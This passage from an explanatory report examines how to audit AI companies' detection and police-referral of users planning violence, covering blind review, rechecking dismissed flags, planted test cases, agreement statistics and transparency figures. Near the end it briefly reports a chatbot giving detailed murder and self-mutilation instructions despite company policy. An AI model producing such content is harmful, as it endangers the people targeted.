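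| Reviewers who would refer the attacker | Harmless files that an average reviewer would refer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 99 | The file stood out, and not referring it was probably a mistake |
| 9 of 10 | 60 of 99 | The reviewers are cautious about nearly everyone, so the file did not stand out much |
| 1 of 10 | 3 of 99 | The file looked ordinary, and careful people would have missed it too |

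In each of the first two rows, nine out of ten reviewers would have called the police about the attacker, but in the second row, catching her would also have meant reporting most of the harmless users. A critic who looked only at her file would treat the two results as the same.

The organiser can measure hindsight bias by giving the same files to a second group and telling them which user became a killer. If 40% of the first group and 80% of the second would have referred her, knowledge of the attack probably accounts for about half of the second group's referrals. Each group would need far more than ten people, because a gap between four and eight out of ten could easily be chance.

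One attacker's file isn't enough to measure how well a company's reviewers detect attackers in general. Organisers would need files from many attackers, so several companies would probably have to contribute. Reading 99 harmless people's chats also intrudes on their privacy, so organisers should remove names and addresses and limit who can see the files. Some details, such as a named target, may be the evidence reviewers need, so replacing a name with a consistent false one is better than leaving a blank.

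For Tumbler Ridge, publicity is now the biggest obstacle. Newspapers have described the attacker's chats, so many potential reviewers will recognise them. The organiser could recruit people from countries where the case got little coverage, ask at the end whether anyone recognised a file, and discard the answers of those who did. Neither OpenAI nor the lawyers suing it should choose the files or the reviewers, since both have a lot of money at stake.

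## Checking whether the warning system works

A blind review of one old case can show whether a company misjudged it, but not how many other planners the company missed or how many harmless people it reported. After Anthropic reported the San Francisco user, a spokesperson called it "our safeguards process working as intended", according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. To test that claim, someone would also have to find out what happened to the people Anthropic didn't report.

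### Why the record misleads

Real attacks are so rare that luck can hide the effect of any change. Suppose a chatbot's users carry out four attacks a year on average, independently of each other. Even if that average stays the same, about one year in eleven will have no more than one attack, and a company that had just rewritten its rules would seem to have prevented some attacks. Companies also tend to rewrite their rules after an unusually bad year, so the next year will probably be better even if the new rules do nothing.

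A company also rarely learns what happened to the users it doesn't refer to the police. Suppose 100 users are planning harm. The software flags 80 of them, and reviewers refer 50 and dismiss 30. Of the 50 who are not referred, two carry out attacks and journalists find their accounts. The other 48 give up, or someone else stops them. If the police confirm every referral, the company knows of 50 successes and two misses, an apparent success rate of 96%, even though it referred only half of the planners.

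Prevention distorts the record in the opposite direction. Suppose a company refers 200 people, ten of whom would have carried out an attack, and the police stop eight of the ten. Counting only completed attacks would suggest that 1% of the referrals were right, when the true figure is 5%. The referrals look less accurate as the police stop more attacks. The company could also make the reverse mistake and claim that it prevented 198 attacks, because 198 of the people it referred never attacked anyone. But the absence of an attack doesn't show that the police prevented one, since the user may have been joking or would have dropped the plan anyway.

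### Rechecking dismissed flags

The simplest way to look for misses is to draw dismissed flags at random and examine them again. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 and finds no real plan. If one dismissed flag in 1,000 did involve a real plan, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor can rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. If the company dismissed a million flags, each about a different person, up to 1,000 of those people could still have been planning harm.

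In the earlier example with a billion users, the software flagged 90 planners and a million harmless people. If reviewers had dismissed all 90 planners, a random sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them 76% of the time, so the reviewers would probably pass the check.

The auditor would have to check about 260,000 of a million dismissed flags to show that no more than ten planners remained among them. Concentrating on the flags where mistakes are most likely takes less work. Suppose reviewers hesitated over 10,000 of the flags before dismissing them. If the auditor checks 3,000 of these and finds no planners, there are probably no more than eight in the group. The auditor still needs a separate sample of the other 990,000, because reviewers may have made their worst mistakes without hesitating.

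These limits assume that the auditor recognises every real plan, but an auditor who rereads the same chat sees only what the first reviewer saw. If the auditor misses half of the real plans, the limit for the million flags doubles to 2,000 people. Reading what each user wrote over the next six months would help, but would intrude further on thousands of people, nearly all of them harmless. A sample of flags also can't reveal planners whom the software never flagged.

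### Putting invented cases in the queue

Airports test their security staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. An AI company could test its reviewers with invented accounts, which would give it a set of cases where it knows the right answer. It almost never has that with real accounts. If reviewers escalate 90 of 100 invented accounts that describe planned harm, the true rate at which they escalate cases of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%.

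The company should also plant harmless accounts that look alarming, such as one belonging to a user who is writing a thriller set in a real town. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by escalating everything. To test the whole process, the company should start some of the invented conversations in an ordinary chat window, where the software has to flag them before any reviewer can see them. Someone outside the review team has to know which cases are fake and stop them before they reach the police.

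Tests with planted cases will probably overstate how well reviewers perform. People who invent a case tend to write what they expect a planner to write, and a fake account may lack the months of conversations about recipes and homework that surround a real threat. Old cases with the names changed are more realistic. Planted cases also make threats more common in the queue, and the volunteers in Wolfe's search experiments missed far fewer targets when targets were common. Reviewers may therefore be more alert during the test than they usually are, though keeping them alert is a good reason to run it.

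Outsiders can run similar tests. Campaigners, for example, posed as children in crisis to test ChatGPT's notices to parents. But the police may visit a researcher who types a realistic murder plan into a live chatbot.

### Comparing reviewers with each other

Having two reviewers judge the same files separately can show how much a decision depends on who reads the case. Their agreement rate is almost useless when reviewers dismiss nearly everything, because two reviewers who each escalated 1% of files at random would still agree 98% of the time.

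Statisticians often use a measure called Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each escalate ten files out of 1,000, and five of those files are the same. They agree on 99% of the files, but kappa is only about 0.5. Of the 15 files that at least one of them escalated, they agree on a third.

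If two reviewers often disagree, at least one of them is making mistakes. But high agreement doesn't prove they are right, because reviewers with the same training may both overlook someone who is planning harm but writes politely.

Comparing two separate sources of cases can also give a rough count of the threats that both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. Suppose the company's software finds 40 threats that later prove real, members of the public report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The software found half of the threats the public reported, so it may have found half of all threats, which would make the total 80. The two lists together contain 50, so about 30 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both the software and the public notice open threats more easily and may miss users who hide their plans.

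### What the police and past attackers can add

Police can tell a company whether they found a weapon, a written plan or a student who meant no harm. Without such replies, the company can't tell which of its referrals were mistakes. But police are probably more likely to reply after an arrest than after a false alarm. Suppose they answer 50 of 200 referrals and confirm 40 threats, a rate of 80%. If only 15 of the other 150 were real, the true rate is about 28%. A company should therefore publish the number of referrals that got no reply. It should also count charges for making a threat, like the Florida woman's, separately from evidence of a plan.

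The most direct evidence of what the system misses comes from people who did attack someone. Researchers could list every attacker in a country over several years and ask each AI company whether that person had an account, whether software flagged it and what the reviewer decided. The list has to include attackers whose chats were unremarkable. Suppose 30 of 40 attackers used a chatbot but only three wrote anything about violence. Even perfect reviewers could then have caught at most three from messages about violence.

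A list of completed attacks leaves out those the company helped prevent, though. Suppose ten users would have attacked, referrals let the police stop eight, and the company had dismissed the other two. Its miss rate is 100% among the completed attacks but 20% among all ten. Adding foiled plots to the list corrects this only to the extent that anyone can tell which would have gone ahead.

### What a useful public report would contain

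| Figure | Details needed to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Flags | The number of people flagged, and the number of users searched |
| Reviews | How many flags a person read, and how long each one waited |
| Bans | How many were for violence, and how many of those users the company also referred |
| Referrals | The number of people, and whether each threat was against a particular person |
| Police action | Separate counts of visits, searches, arrests and referrals without a reply |
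| Confirmed threats | What counts as confirmed, and who decides |
| Errors | Results from rechecked flags and planted cases, with the range of uncertainty |
| Appeals | How many users appealed, and how many won |

The number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrong bans, since many wrongly banned people will open an account elsewhere instead of appealing. Referrals need some equivalent way to find mistakes, because a harmless person who never learns of a report can't complain about it.

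The company should give these figures by country, because the same referral may lead to a phone call in one place and weeks in custody in another. Combining the figures for small countries would keep very small counts from identifying people. If a report lists one referral in Iceland for a quarter, neighbours who saw the police car may work out whom it concerns.

Quarterly figures are comparable only if the rules stay the same. If a company relaxes its test for referral in May, referrals will probably rise in June even if users are no more dangerous. The company could apply both the old and new tests to a sample of cases from the same month and publish the difference.

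### What companies publish now

OpenAI's most detailed figures are about police requests for data. For July to December 2025, OpenAI reported the number of requests, the number that led it to hand over data, and the number of accounts involved. The totals for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
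|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, not chats | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content of chats | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

None of this measures how well OpenAI finds dangerous users, and a rise in requests may only mean that more detectives have thought to ask. But the 2025 report would be a good model for reporting on referrals, because it includes requests that led to no disclosure. OpenAI reported disclosing data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. The only number it has published for its own referrals is the third-quarter total of more than 200.

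It also matters to count accounts as well as requests. The 146 successful requests for account details covered 307 accounts, so the number of requests would be a poor guide to how many people they affected. The number of child exploitation reports can instead exceed the number of people involved, since OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image and also counts follow-up reports. Similarly, 200 violence referrals could concern fewer than 200 people.

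Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish more, including figures on complaints and on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. OpenAI's report under the Act covers only users in the EU and breaks down some figures by member state. But the required figures cover every kind of forbidden content, and Article 15 does not list among them the reports to police that Article 18 requires.

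OpenAI has promised to publish its Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. According to Rijo, the report will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing bans, referrals by country or the number of chats it ends automatically. The company has promised "meaningful findings" but will choose which findings qualify. Readers of the first edition can check whether it includes dismissed cases and mistakes as well as successes.

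Some errors would be easy to count. Constantin reports that OpenAI estimates which users are under 18 and lets adults it misclassifies prove their age through an outside company. The number who do so would be a minimum count of wrongly restricted adults, because some will accept the restrictions rather than hand over identification. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing an error rate for this system either.

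### How three companies describe their handling of violent content

*AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines what Anthropic, Baidu (which makes the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot) and Meta (which makes the Llama models) say on their websites about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Markus Brinsa describes the paper as a search for the chain of decisions between a flag and a call to the police.

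A related entry by Aaronson and Moreno on a research-sharing site is titled *The Illusion of AI Responsibility and Violent Content*, which suggests that they were not reassured. Brinsa makes a narrower complaint that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to the conversations it doesn't report.

Reading companies' websites is a sound way to find out what the public can know, but it doesn't reliably show what reviewers do. A company may have a careful process that it doesn't describe, or describe one that its staff have no time to follow. Readers also can't learn from a policy whether the product follows it. In an earlier paper, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) contrasted OpenAI's statement that it doesn't permit ChatGPT to produce violent content with a reporter's discovery in July 2025 that the chatbot gave detailed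 instructions for murder and self-mutilation.

The three companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic runs its own chatbot and can read what users write, whereas anyone can download a Llama model and run it without Meta seeing what they write. Baidu operates under Chinese law. OpenAI, which has disclosed the most about its referrals, is not among the three. Researchers cannot calculate an error rate from public statements, however many companies they study.

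### Whether to publish the exact criteria

Companies have reason to keep some details secret. If software flagged only accounts that mentioned a gun three times in a week, a planner who knew this would mention it only twice. Few angry people would study such a rule before typing, but those who did might be the most dangerous. Published error rates can help them too. If a company announced that it missed most threats in a certain language, a planner who spoke that language would know to use it.

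The argument is much weaker for the standard that reviewers apply once they have read a chat. Suppose a company announces that it refers users who seem to have a credible plan to kill someone. Someone with such a plan could avoid referral only by hiding it from the chatbot, which would make it harder to get the chatbot's help. Novelists and people with violent thoughts they don't intend to act on would learn what the company reports. Publishing the standard would probably do more good than harm, and the company can still keep its word lists and numerical cut-offs private.

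Outsiders still need a way to check the part that companies keep private. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* objects that American companies made important safety decisions alone and that no Canadian regulator could examine those decisions. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, published plans for reducing risks and independent enforcement.

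A confidential audit could meet much of this need. The auditor would read the secret criteria, recheck dismissed flags and plant test cases, then publish the error rates and an opinion without revealing the criteria. The auditor must choose the sample, because a company that picks the files can leave out its worst mistakes. The auditor also needs the right to contradict the company in public. If the company pays for the audit and can choose someone else next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should appoint the auditor.

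Readers would still have to trust an auditor whose evidence they can't see, much as they have to trust the SEC about the airline trades. More than one auditor could examine the same sample, but only if the company keeps the files. Keeping a million dismissed chats for years would create an archive of private and embarrassing messages, nearly all from harmless people. A company could instead keep a random few thousand each quarter, plus some of the cases reviewers found hardest, and delete the rest on its normal schedule.
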